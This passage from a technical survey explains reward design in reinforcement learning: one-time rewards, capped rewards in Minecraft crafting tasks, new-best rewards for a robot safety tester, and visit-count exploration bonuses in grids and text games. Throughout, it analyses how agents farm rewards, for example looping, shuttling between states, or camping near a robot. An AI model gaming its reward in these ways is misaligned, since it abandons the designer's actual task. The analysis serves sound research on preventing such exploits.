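| No flag, half of recorded presses paid | 50 | 10 | Press again and again |
| No flag, one in twenty recorded presses paid | 9.95 | 10 | Leave |

An agent that expects 50 from pressing will collect only 1. As it keeps pressing, the unpaid presses lower the average until it switches to leaving. It then presses only when exploring at random, so nearly all of its presses are first presses and the average rises again, which means neither preference is stable. If the agent acts at random 10 percent of the time, choosing equally between the two actions, about 5 percent of its presses pay while it prefers pressing and about 95 percent while it prefers leaving.

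The agent is worse off before it has found the exit, because it then estimates the value of leaving as 0 and pressing looks better for any positive q. Designers most need intermediate rewards at this stage of training. If the flag is visible, the agent also estimates the value of pressing as 0 once it has received the reward, so it has no reason to prefer pressing.

Better training would not entirely remove the repetition. If the agent has no memory and cannot see the flag, its best policy in this room is to press with a probability of about 69 percent at each step and leave otherwise. This policy has an expected return of 10.47, compared with 10.9 when the flag is visible. The agent presses 2.2 times per episode on average, although only the first press is rewarded.

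### Adding the record to the input

The direct remedy is to show the agent which rewards it has already received. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) does this for exploration bonuses with a method called SOFE. Berseth also co-authored the crafting experiments. One of the bonuses used is a one-time reward of 1 for the first visit to each state, and another shrinks with every visit. Training programs already record visits to calculate such bonuses, but normally don't give the record to the agent. SOFE adds it to the agent's input, so the same input always comes with the same bonus. A separate small network processes the record before the agent chooses an action.

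They tested the method in a 32-by-32 maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated moves. Agents with only the completion reward never reached the goal during training. With exploration bonuses, PPO, a version of PPO with memory, and A2C (another common training algorithm) came close to the best possible result only when the agent could also see the record. A network with memory could in principle track its own visits, so this result suggests that supplying the record is more reliable than expecting the agent to learn to keep one. The comparison used six runs per condition and covered bonuses based on visits within an episode and across all of training.

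Another test shows that the agents used the record. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues edited the record by hand so that only one cell in the maze appeared unvisited, the trained agents went to that cell.

The numerical results come from DeepSea, a square grid where the agent starts at the top left and must reach the bottom right. It moves down one row per step, choosing only left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, reaching the goal earns 1, and the best possible return is 0.99. The table compares SOFE, using the standard value-learning algorithm DQN, with DeRL, an earlier method that trains one policy to explore and another to do the task.

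| Grid size | SOFE with DQN | Best of three DeRL versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

SOFE did better on the three largest grids, but only with DQN. With PPO or A2C, it scored 0.13 or less on all three. The DQN results also varied widely. On the largest grid, the score was 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.33. DeepSea doesn't test farming, because the agent moves down at every step and can never return to a cell within an episode. The maze results are more relevant, because agents there can go back and forth.

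The remedy makes the agent's input larger. Ten one-time rewards need only ten yes-or-no entries, but these have 1,024 possible combinations, and the agent may meet the same scene with any of them. Large spaces need a coarser record. On a three-dimensional map measuring 120 by 120, Creus Castanyer and colleagues divided the ground into a 24-by-24 grid and counted visits to each square.

### A single payment can still change the best plan

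As the 10-step loop showed, a one-time reward can make a detour part of the best plan, even if the agent can see the flag. The detour wastes time unless it collects something useful for the task.

When there are many one-time rewards, an agent can earn more by collecting them than by finishing the task. Imagine an episode of 100 steps without discounting, with a finish 50 steps away that earns 5. Twelve objects lie near the start, each earning 1 and taking eight steps to fetch and bring back. An agent that finishes has time for only six objects and earns 11, while one that fetches all twelve and never finishes earns 12. The second agent never earns the same reward twice, but it still ignores the task. Without discounting, if all the one-time rewards add up to less than the completion reward, finishing earns more than collecting everything and stopping. The same concern applies to limits that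 let an agent earn a reward several times.

Once the flag is part of the state, the designer can also remove the distortion by making the one-time reward potential-based. The potential is 0 before the event and 1 after it. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 when the event happens, loses 0.01 on each later step and loses 1 on the step that ends the episode. The discounted sum is zero, so the detour no longer increases the agent's return, but the agent still gets a positive signal when the event happens.

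### Supplies that run out in plain view

An agent can observe when a depleting source has run out. In the Hunting task, the usual deer ran away from the agent, and environment shaping added easy deer that walked towards it. Catching either kind counted as completing the task. Once the agent had eaten the easy deer, only the difficult ones were left, and it had to learn to chase them.

A memoryless agent can handle this kind of limit because the paid action, such as catching a deer, disappears along with the reward. The agent only needs to know whether a deer is within reach, not how many remain outside its view. Metal on the floor is different because the agent can pick it up whether or not it still pays.

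Depletion also guides learning by letting the agent practise the last stage of a task first. Co-Reyes and colleagues analyse a version of Hunting that starts with food nearby and provides axes once the food is gone. Suppose a task has three stages, each requiring two correct actions in a row out of six possible actions. A random agent gets through all three about once in 46,656 attempts. If it can learn the stages one at a time, each takes about 36 attempts, or 108 altogether. Co-Reyes and colleagues measured a smaller but still useful gain. In Factory, a random agent needed 407 steps on average to earn its first reward when workers walked towards it, compared with 908 without this help.

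The agents trained this way did well on the original task without the extra help. However, the comparison with the one-time reward does not isolate the effect of visible depletion, because environment shaping also made the early task easier and had no penalty for dropping things. Environment shaping also requires a designer who can change the training world, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

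### A bonus slot that closes without paying

One-time rewards can also fail because of how the flag is set. In *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, Lei and Lei (2026) describe such a case on AITRAP, a public platform where 22 language-model agents extend one another's chains of reasoning and earn credits. They examined its rules and records over nine days in October 2026, when the platform held about 96,000 reasoning steps.

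The platform gives a bonus of 180 credits to the first agent to continue certain steps deep in a chain. To prevent farming, an agent can't earn the bonus by continuing its own step. But a self-continuation still counts as the first, so no other agent can then earn the bonus for that step.

Lei and Lei inferred this rule from the platform's code and illustrate it with four steps. The two that another agent continued first have a recorded total of 285 credits, and the two that their own creator continued first have 105. All four examples come from the paper's first author, who also runs the platform. A few other steps met all the known conditions but earned no bonus, and the audit did not establish why. It also did not test whether the rule changed agents' behaviour.

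Lei and Lei suggest rewarding the first continuation by a different agent, regardless of what the creator did before. For one-time rewards generally, this means setting the flag when the reward is given, not when an agent first attempts the action.

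## Capped rewards: Minecraft items and a robot safety tester

A one-time reward is too coarse when the agent needs several of the same thing. This is often the case in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. To make an iron pickaxe, a player first needs a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and a furnace. Making all five items takes 11 wooden planks (including those used for sticks), 11 blocks of cobblestone and 3 iron ingots. One log gives four planks, so three logs are enough for the crafting, and a fourth provides fuel for the furnace.

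With a cap, the agent earns a reward for each of the first few logs it chops and nothing for later ones. This is a compromise between rewarding only the first log, which gives the agent no direct incentive to chop more, and rewarding every log, which lets it keep collecting rewards by chopping until time runs out.

### Twelve events worth 140 points

In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make an iron pickaxe from an empty inventory in randomly generated worlds. An episode lasts 120 decisions. Each decision is a short written instruction, such as "chop the nearest tree", which a separate program carries out for about two seconds of game time. Twelve events earn rewards, each with its own cap.

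| Event | Reward each time | Cap | Most it can earn | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine a log | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Craft planks | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Craft a crafting table | 3 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Open the crafting table | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Craft a stick | 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 8 | 28 |
| Mine cobblestone | 4 | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 20 | 1 | 20 | 60 |
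| Craft a furnace | 8 | 1 | 8 | 68 |
| Mine iron ore | 4 | 3 | 12 | 80 |
| Smelt an iron ingot | 10 | 3 | 30 | 110 |
| Craft the iron pickaxe | 30 | 1 | 30 | 140 |

If event e has happened n_e times, earns r_e each time and has a cap of c_e, the agent's total so far is

Σ r_e · min(n_e, c_e),

and the reward for a decision is the increase in this total. The counts never go down during an episode, so the agent can't undo an event and earn the same reward again. The agent's prompt also lists the counts, which lets it work out which rewards are still available.

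With these caps, logs can supply at most 4 of the 140 points, compared with 30 for the iron pickaxe. Without the caps, 30 logs would be worth as much as the pickaxe. Breaking a log by hand takes about three seconds, as Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) report in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an earlier OpenAI project on Minecraft. An agent surrounded by trees could therefore chop at most 80 logs in a four-minute episode. Without the caps, these would earn 80 points, which is less than the 140 for the whole chain but far more than the trained agents earned on average.

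Discounting makes chopping more attractive. Xu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per decision for the single agent in their comparison. At one log every 1.5 decisions, endless chopping would be worth about 12.5 points. An agent that has just built the furnace can still earn 72 points, all of which depend on iron. If those points arrived together after T decisions, they would be worth 72 × 0.95^T, which drops below 12.5 once T exceeds 34. An agent with trees nearby and iron far away would then do better by chopping. With the cap, further chopping earns nothing, so it is worth looking for iron at any distance.

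Other rewards are better to farm than logs. If each crafting action counts once, however many items it makes, one log earns 1 point, turning it into planks earns 2, and turning the planks into two batches of sticks earns 8. Three logs used this way would earn 33 points, more than the pickaxe. Opening the crafting table uses up no materials, and if the agent could open it at will, 47 openings would earn more than the whole chain.

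The intermediate rewards still add up to 110, nearly four times the reward for the pickaxe, but they come from steps that lead to it. An agent that never looks for iron can earn at most 68, and one that has earned all 110 already has the ingots it needs. A total this large would be risky if the rewards came from unrelated tasks, like the twelve objects in the earlier example.

### What the swarm experiment can show

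To study teamwork, Xu and colleagues trained three language models, called Logger, Miner and Smith, that bid for the right to make each decision. On 32 new worlds, the three models together earned 41.5 points on average, while a single model trained with a similar amount of computing earned 20.3. Every run used the capped reward, so the experiment didn't test whether the caps prevented farming.

The pattern of turns is compatible with the caps working as intended. Near the end of an episode, Logger took about 80 percent of the turns before reinforcement learning and about 45 percent afterwards, while Miner's share rose from about 10 to 40 percent. But the agents also became more skilled during training, which alone could have shifted turns towards mining.

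A sample prompt shows an agent that has reached some of the caps. At decision 102 of 120, it has a stone pickaxe and a furnace and is tunnelling in search of iron. Its last six instructions have produced some stone and coal but no reward, since coal isn't on the list of rewarded items and cobblestone has reached its cap. It has no sticks and only one plank, so it would have to chop another log to make the iron pickaxe. That log would earn nothing by itself because the agent has already collected five.

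In a more successful episode, the team made the pickaxe at decision 74, which left almost no reward for the remaining 46 decisions. This does no harm if the designer wants only the pickaxe, but once it is made, the reward gives the agent no reason to do anything else useful.

### Dividing the reward by the quantity

A cap limits how much reward an agent can earn from an event, but the agent may still put too much effort into reaching the cap. To address this, Baker and colleagues (2022) divided the reward for each type of item by the number of items that could earn it. Their agent first learned to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. It used a simulated mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second.

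| Stage | Number of items that earn a reward | Total for each type of item |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestone, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 1 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamond | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes, without a cap | 8 for every 3 diamonds, 8 for every pickaxe |

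Each plank earns 1/20, so all twenty together earn as much as one crafting table. If each plank earned 1, the twenty would earn as much as 20 tables even with the cap, and the agent might keep making planks instead of a table. Xu and colleagues' reward doesn't equalize items this way, since three blocks of cobblestone earn 12 and the furnace earns 8.

Baker and colleagues chose the quantities by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe through everything needed to make it. They added coal and torches, and raised the limit on logs from the 5 required to 8 because a human player would find the spare wood useful. The agent rarely collected the extra logs, placed the torches or burned the coal. The three extra logs were worth only 3/8 of a point in total, so setting the log cap too high had little effect.

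The Minecraft reward has no cap on diamonds or diamond pickaxes, to encourage the agent to continue after its first success. Uncapped rewards are reasonable when the repeated event is itself the goal, as long as dropping a diamond and picking it up again doesn't count as finding another.

Baker and colleagues also describe how their reward could mislead the agent. After making a wooden pickaxe, a player should spend a few seconds picking up the crafting table, because making a stone pickaxe requires one. But the quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to leave the table behind and dig straight down. Each reward is sensible by itself, and no cap would change the order in which the agent is drawn to them.

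This is mainly a problem for an agent that hasn't yet learned to make the stone pickaxe. Spending three seconds picking up the table delays the cobblestone by 60 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the delay reduces the cobblestone's value by at most 0.06, while the stone pickaxe is worth 1. The delay is clearly worthwhile once the agent can estimate the pickaxe's value, but until then the agent accounts only for the loss.

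The trained agent got past this point, making an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, finding diamonds in almost 20 percent and making a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players with the same goal managed 57, 15 and 12 percent. Without pretraining, an agent given the same rewards never learned to collect logs reliably. As in the swarm experiment, there was no comparison without caps, and each result came from a single training run.

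### When the designer doesn't know the recipe

Both Minecraft rewards depend on someone knowing how many logs and stones the task requires. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could supply such knowledge by asking Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, for the recipes of 391 Minecraft items. Codex named the right ingredients for 66 percent of the items, but got the whole recipe right, including quantities, for only 55 percent. For the 37 items involved in making tools, the figures were 81 and 69 percent.

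The agent, DECKARD, used these recipes to choose what to practise, and corrected them when they turned out to be wrong. It could tolerate errors in quantity, which often just left it with spare ingredients. Such errors would matter more in a cap copied from the same recipes. If the cap were too low, the reward would stop while the agent still needed more, and if it were too high, the agent would be rewarded for unnecessary gathering.

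DECKARD mostly avoids the problem of repeated rewards by splitting the task into subgoals. Each subgoal is to obtain one kind of item, and the attempt ends with a reward when the item enters the inventory, so the agent can't stay to collect the same reward again. DECKARD also uses the recipes to decide which subgoals to skip. It learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps with the language model and 32 million without it.

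### After the last reward in Crafter

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone sword and finding a diamond. Each achievement earns 1 point the first time in an episode and nothing for repeats. The agent also gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO for 10 billion steps and then studied how much future reward it predicted at each moment.

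Crafter shows that rewarding a resource only once can be enough even when the agent needs more of it. Only the first piece of wood earns a reward, but the table, the three pickaxes and the three swords all use wood. The trained agent still made an iron pickaxe in 96.6 percent of episodes, presumably because each object it made from the wood earned its own point. Learning was slow, though, and after 100 million steps the agent made one in only 35.3 percent of episodes.

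After the agent had collected most of the points, its predicted future reward fell to about zero, and 69 percent of 10,000 test episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the health reward. Losing a point of health and regaining it later gives a total reward slightly below zero after discounting, and the agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health lost to starvation. Lava ends the episode at once without a penalty. Just before entering the lava, the agent predicted a negative future reward in 72 percent of cases, and in 99 percent it was very low on food, water or energy.

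Dying was sometimes the better choice under this reward, but the agent also died in many episodes when it could still have earned more. Of the episodes in which it hadn't found a diamond, 64 percent ended in lava, even though the diamond was still worth a point. A distant and uncertain point can be worth less than the expected health penalties of pursuing it.

Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped walking into lava, and it found diamonds and ate ripe plants (the two hardest achievements) more often. They trained only one agent with each reward, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The cap alone wouldn't have driven the earlier agent into lava, because surviving with no reward left to earn is no worse than ending the episode. But once the main rewards run out, small reward terms that hardly mattered before can determine the agent's behavior.

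### Paying only for a new best

A cap works for things that can be counted. For a continuous score, such as closeness to a goal, the equivalent is to reward only improvements on the best score so far in the episode. If M_t is the best score up to step t, the reward at that step is M_t − M_{t−1}. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to M_T − M_0, so the agent can't earn more by lowering its score and raising it again.

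In the robot-navigation task in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the robot earned 1 point for each metre it got closer to its goal, lost 1 for each metre it moved away, and earned 2.5 for stopping within 3 metres. In one run it started 7.1 metres away and stopped at 2.0 metres, for a total of 7.6. The table uses these numbers, without the 2.5 for stopping, to show what other behaviour would earn under three different rules.

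| Behaviour | Gains only, retreat free | Gains minus losses | New best only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches to 2.0 metres and stays | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Approaches, then returns to the start | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Makes ten such round trips | 51 | 0 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only a new best has an advantage over subtracting losses when the agent has to retreat temporarily, for example to get around a wall. The agent loses no reward by retreating, and it earns more only when it gets closer than before. But the agent also keeps the full 5.1 after walking all the way back, so the final position needs its own reward. The agent must also be able to see its best score so far, for the same reason that it needs to see which one-time rewards it has collected.

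The rule should reward the improvement over the previous best, not the whole score. If each new best earned the full score, an agent that went from 0 to 5 in steps of 1 would earn 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while one that got there in a single jump would earn 5, so agents would gain by improving as slowly as possible.

Noise is another weakness. For example, a model might score how well a short video of the agent matches the words "chop a tree", with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that stands still for 100 steps can then expect its best score to be about 0.25 above the true one. After 1,000 steps the excess is about 0.32, and it keeps growing at a slower and slower rate as the agent waits.

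### A tester that stays close to danger

A maximum is most useful when one extreme event matters more than a long run of moderate ones, as in safety testing. Suppose an agent controls a simulated pedestrian and has to find situations in which a mobile robot causes a collision. Collisions are rare, so the designer gives each step a risk score from 0 to 1, based on how close the pedestrian and robot are. A collision scores 1 and ends the episode.

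If the return is the sum of these scores, the tester can earn more by avoiding collisions. Walking beside the robot at a risk of 0.6 for a 200-step episode earns 120, while approaching for 19 steps at an average risk of 0.3 and then colliding earns 6.7. Walking beside the robot is camping, even though the pedestrian may travel a long way, because its position relative to the robot hardly changes.

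Ending the episode when the tester lingers near the robot doesn't necessarily help. If the episode stops after ten consecutive steps with a risk above 0.5, the tester can stay close for nine steps, step back for one and repeat, which earns at least 108. Stopping as soon as the risk passes 0.5 would end the episode before most real collisions, since the pedestrian has to get close before the robot can hit it.

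With the maximum in place of the sum, a collision now earns more than walking beside the robot, because the collision earns 1 and the walk earns 0.6 however long it lasts. The designer can still use a standard training algorithm if each step is rewarded only for raising the maximum. An approach that reaches a risk of 0.3, then 0.6 and then a collision earns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

However, the maximum does not reward repeated good work. If the simulation continued after a collision, a tester that exposed three different faults in one episode would earn the same as one that exposed a single fault. Across episodes, the tester could also keep reproducing whichever collision is easiest to cause. The designer could keep separate maximums for front, side and rear collisions and add them, as the Minecraft reward adds up twelve capped events. But this requires knowing in advance which kinds of failure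 to look for, and finding unexpected failures is a large part of a tester's job.

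## Bonuses that shrink with each visit: exploration in grids and text games

A designer who can't list in advance what an agent should find can reward novelty instead. An exploration bonus is an intermediate reward for reaching states that the agent has rarely or never seen. The training program multiplies it by a chosen weight and adds it to the task reward.

An agent can farm an exploration bonus by repeatedly leaving and re-entering a room if the reward function keeps no record of past visits. The usual defence is to count the visits to each state and reduce the bonus as the count grows.

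### Three schedules for the same visits

Under the 1/√N schedule, the Nth visit to a state gives the base reward divided by √N, so a base reward of 1 becomes 0.71 on the second visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Under geometric decay, each visit gives a fixed fraction of the previous visit's reward, for example 90 percent. The first-visit rule gives the full reward the first time the agent visits each state and nothing after that.

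The table uses a base reward of 1. Its last column shows the number of loops in the agent's best plan for the earlier 10-step loop, with γ = 0.99, a finish 50 steps away and a completion reward of 5.

| Schedule | Total for 100 visits | Total for 10,000 visits | Loops before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 10,000 | Never finishes |
| 1/√N | 18.6 | 198.5 | 9 |
| Geometric, 90 percent | Just under 10 | Just under 10 | 11 |
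| First visit only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A bonus of 1/√N on the Nth visit slows farming but doesn't limit the total, which grows roughly as 2√N − 1.46. Without discounting, an agent needs about 2,600 visits to collect a total of 100. If the bonus instead starts at 1 and is multiplied by a fraction d after each visit, the total stays below 1/(1 − d), however often the agent returns.

A bounded total bonus doesn't guarantee that the agent leaves sooner. In the example, another loop is worth the delay as long as it gives a bonus of more than about 0.32. The 1/√N bonus falls below that on the tenth visit and the geometric one on the twelfth, because 1/√N drops faster at the start. Without discounting, delay doesn't reduce the value of later rewards, so an agent with time to spare will collect every remaining bonus before it finishes.

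The schedules also differ in how strongly they reward visiting new cells. Suppose one agent makes 100 moves between two cells, entering each 50 times, while another enters 100 different cells. Under 1/√N, the first agent earns 25.5 and the second earns 100. The first-visit rule reduces the first agent's total to 2 and leaves the second's at 100.

### Counts that last and counts that reset

The visit count can run over all of training or restart in every episode. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Stanton and Clune with first separating these two kinds of novelty.

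A bonus based on lifetime visit counts fades over training. Under 1/√N, an agent that has visited a state 10,000 times gets a bonus of 0.01 for the next visit, so the bonus eventually stops distorting the task. But each of the next hundred visits also earns about 0.01. Within a late episode, the bonus for a familiar state is therefore small but nearly constant, and only the larger bonuses for less familiar states draw the agent away.

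Episodic counts reduce the bonus for revisiting a state within the same episode. The full bonus returns in the next episode, so the agent always has an incentive to explore, but the bonus also keeps distorting its objective throughout training.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compares lifetime and episodic bonuses on MultiRoom, a task from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. The agent must cross several rooms with lava walls, and touching a wall ends the episode. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, and without a bonus the agents scored close to 0. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N and the episodic bonus used the first-visit rule, both based on the agent's position. The table gives the average reward over five runs.

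| Maps used in training | Lifetime count | Episodic count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifetime count fails when there are many maps because visits to a position on one map use up the bonus for the same position on all the others, where that position might lead to the goal. The episodic count avoids this by resetting for each map.

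The ranking reverses in Corridors, a task with one fixed map and several dead ends. The lifetime bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10, with large differences between runs. An episodic count resets each episode, so an agent that goes down a useless corridor once per episode earns the same bonus on its thousandth trip as on its first. The episodic bonus prevents repetition within an episode but not across episodes.

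The experiment changes both the schedule and the reset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Henaff and colleagues also tried an episodic 1/√N bonus and report, without giving figures, that it did worse than the first-visit rule. Multiplying a lifetime bonus by an episodic one gave more reliable results across tasks with one map or many.

Bonuses can also slow learning on tasks that don't need them. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and trained it on Atari games for 200 million frames. One was a lifetime 1/√N bonus that used estimated counts because the exact same screen rarely recurs. It reached about 5,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions did poorly. But it did worse than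 random exploration on four of five mostly easy games. The paper tuned the bonus's weight on *Montezuma's Revenge* alone, which may explain part of the loss.

### Looking for a coin in text games

An earlier paper, *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2018), compared lifetime and episodic bonuses on generated text games in which the player has to find a coin at the far end of a chain of rooms. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and answers with a two-word command such as "go north". It can form ten commands, of which the game recognizes five.

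Easy games have no dead ends. Medium games have one dead end attached to each room on the route, and hard games have two. A game's level is the length of the shortest route, from 5 to 30. Most training episodes lasted at most 50 steps.

The lifetime bonus was n^(−1/3), where n is the number of times the agent had seen the current text since training began. This falls more slowly than 1/√n, and the bonuses from 100 sightings of the same text add up to about 31. The episodic bonus was 1 the first time a text appeared in an episode and 0 afterwards. Yuan and colleagues counted texts alone because most commands leave the player in the same place, so counting each combination of text and command would have rewarded the agent for trying invalid commands.

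They tested both bonuses with two kinds of network. One received the current text and the previous command, and the other also had a memory of earlier steps. Without a bonus, both kinds failed even on simple games. The lifetime bonus helped somewhat, but less as the games became harder. The episodic bonus still helped a lot in harder games, where memory also mattered more. When agents learned between 2 and 100 different level-10 games at once, the episodic bonus again worked better in the harder modes, even though each game kept its own lifetime counts. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

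The comparison with no bonus is flawed because Yuan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 for the agents without a bonus and 0.5 for the others. At 0.5, a coin ten steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value, compared with about a third at 0.9. The agents with a bonus were therefore mostly learning to find new rooms and came across the coin on the way.

The two bonuses shared a discount factor, which may explain much of the gap between them. Once the agent has visited each room in a stretch 1,000 times, the lifetime bonus there is 0.1 per step whether the agent advances or turns back. After discounting, an unseen room five steps ahead adds only about 0.03 to the value of advancing. The episodic bonus gives 1 for each step into a room that is new in that episode and 0 for turning back.

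Yuan and colleagues then tested whether what the agents had learned carried over to unfamiliar games. They trained agents with the episodic bonus on up to 500 level-10 games and tested them on ten unseen games at each of several levels. During testing, the agents stopped learning, received no bonus, and had 200 steps per game. After training on 500 easy games, both kinds of network almost perfectly solved unseen easy games at level 30, which were three times as long as the training games.

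On hard games, test results eventually began to fall even though training results kept improving. Yuan and colleagues therefore used ten further games to pick the best moment to stop training. With training stopped at that point, the network without memory solved the unseen hard games almost perfectly. Its commands showed that it always tried the exits in anticlockwise order, except when backing out of dead ends.

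That method needs only the previous command, which the network could see, so this agent didn't need a record of past visits in its input, unlike the maze agents. But the method works only because these maps contain no circular routes. On a map with one, the agent could circle forever, a weakness this test couldn't reveal.

### Back and forth between two states

Exploration bonuses can depend on more than visit counts. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) rewards an agent for changing its surroundings. A neural network turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the bonus is the distance between the lists before and after an action. In a maze of seven rooms, the trained agent received an average bonus of 0.049 for opening a door and 0.018 for moving forward.

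An agent could farm this bonus by alternating between two very different states, so Raileanu and Rocktäschel divide it by √N, where N counts visits to the new state in the current episode. They also trained an agent without the counts in a maze of 12 rooms. It never visited more than 10 different states per episode on average, and after training it went back and forth between two. With the counts, the average rose to about 100 states, and the trained agent visited each one once on its way to the goal.

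The arithmetic of the 12-room maze, where an episode lasts up to 240 steps, makes this plausible. Suppose every step changes the list of numbers by 1. Without the counts, shuttling earns 240 and a walk through 100 new states earns 100. The counts reduce the shuttling total to 41 and leave the walk's at 100. Shuttling would still earn more if each of its steps changed the numbers about 2.5 times as much as a step of the walk.

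The agent without counts still solved the easier tasks, but took longer. The training algorithm includes a term that encourages varied actions, which sometimes helped the agent escape its loop. Without that term, the agent either settled on a poor policy or failed completely. An agent rewarded only by the episodic counts, with no bonus for change, solved none of the tasks.

RIDE's bonus doesn't fade as training continues, because opening a door always changes the observation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues object in *NovelD* that the agent may then never settle on the best policy for the actual task. Their bonus uses lifetime novelty, measured as the error of a neural network trained to predict the outputs of another, fixed network. This error is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks with each visit. When the agent moves from a familiar state to a less familiar one, it earns the increase in novelty.

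In NovelD, Zhang and colleagues give a decrease in novelty a reward of zero instead of a penalty. The agent could then gain by going back and forth, as with the first bicycle reward, so NovelD gives the bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode. This rule limits farming but doesn't restore the guarantee that potential-based rewards provide. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that the bonus may still change which policy is best.

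When Zhang and colleagues removed the first-visit rule, performance fell. Adding the rule to a plain novelty bonus helped, but NovelD still did much better. The effect was larger in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), where RIDE, NovelD and a third method, AGAC, all failed to learn a grid task without their episodic counts. The original papers had presented the counts as a practical addition rather than a central part of the method.

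Researchers have also treated the choice of schedule as a detail. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) includes a version of NovelD that divides the bonus by the square root of the episodic count instead of using the first-visit rule. The stated reason is consistency with the other methods compared, not better results.

### When every state looks new

A visit count can limit farming only if the program recognises when the agent has returned to a state. MiniHack observations include a clock, so no two observations in an episode are identical. If the program counts whole observations, every step registers as a first visit and the count no longer limits farming. In 2022 experiments by Henaff and colleagues, NovelD failed completely on two MiniHack tasks for this reason.

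Counting only the agent's position solved MultiRoom, and counting only the game's text messages solved Freeze, but neither count solved both of those tasks. A designer therefore has to know which part of the observation matters for each task, which undermines the reason for rewarding novelty.

E3B replaces exact counts with a measure of how much an observation differs from earlier ones in the episode. It learns which features to compare by predicting the agent's actions from consecutive observations, so those features are unlikely to include a clock that the agent can't affect. Where the states are simple and distinct, the bonus reduces to 1/N. The bonuses from a hundred visits then add up to about 5.2, much less than under 1/√N, although this sum also grows without limit.

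### A bonus for outputs with nothing to teach

A count bonus can keep an agent busy even after it has nothing left to learn. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then stays off. In play mode, the display stays on, and the agent's button presses produce digits and random colours by a rule it already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

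Inspection is the better way to explore. An agent that inspects learns something it could never learn by waiting, because a silent alarm might still ring later. The agent also knows the rule, so it can work out what the display would have shown, apart from chance variation.

An agent earns a larger bonus by playing with the buttons than by inspecting. Each observation has one of four labels and earns 1/√(N + 1) if its label has appeared N times before. With the display off, nearly all observations have the same label. Over 64 steps, an inspecting agent earns at most about 16, while an agent that varies its button presses earns about 24. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

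Extending the horizon to infinity doesn't help, because neither the total reward nor the long-run average then distinguishes an agent that inspects from one that doesn't. Every policy collects an infinite total because the 1/√N sum has no limit, and every policy averages zero because the bonuses shrink towards zero.

The first-visit rule would reduce the agent's gain from playing, but over a long run the agent would still prefer to play. An agent with the display on eventually sees all four labels, while an inspecting agent sees at most three. The bonus counts new labels even when they give the agent no information. The proof concerns policies that maximise the bonus exactly and receive no other reward, so it doesn't show how often agents in training would skip the inspection.

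### Formulas that pay more for repetition

A bonus meant to encourage exploration can even grow when the agent stays put. In *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2022) compared each episode with the one before so that the bonus wouldn't fade over training. They divide each state's distance from states in the previous episode by its distance from other states in the current one, and in their experiments the bonus is the square root of this ratio. If the agent lingers in a small area, the second distance becomes tiny, which makes the bonus large.

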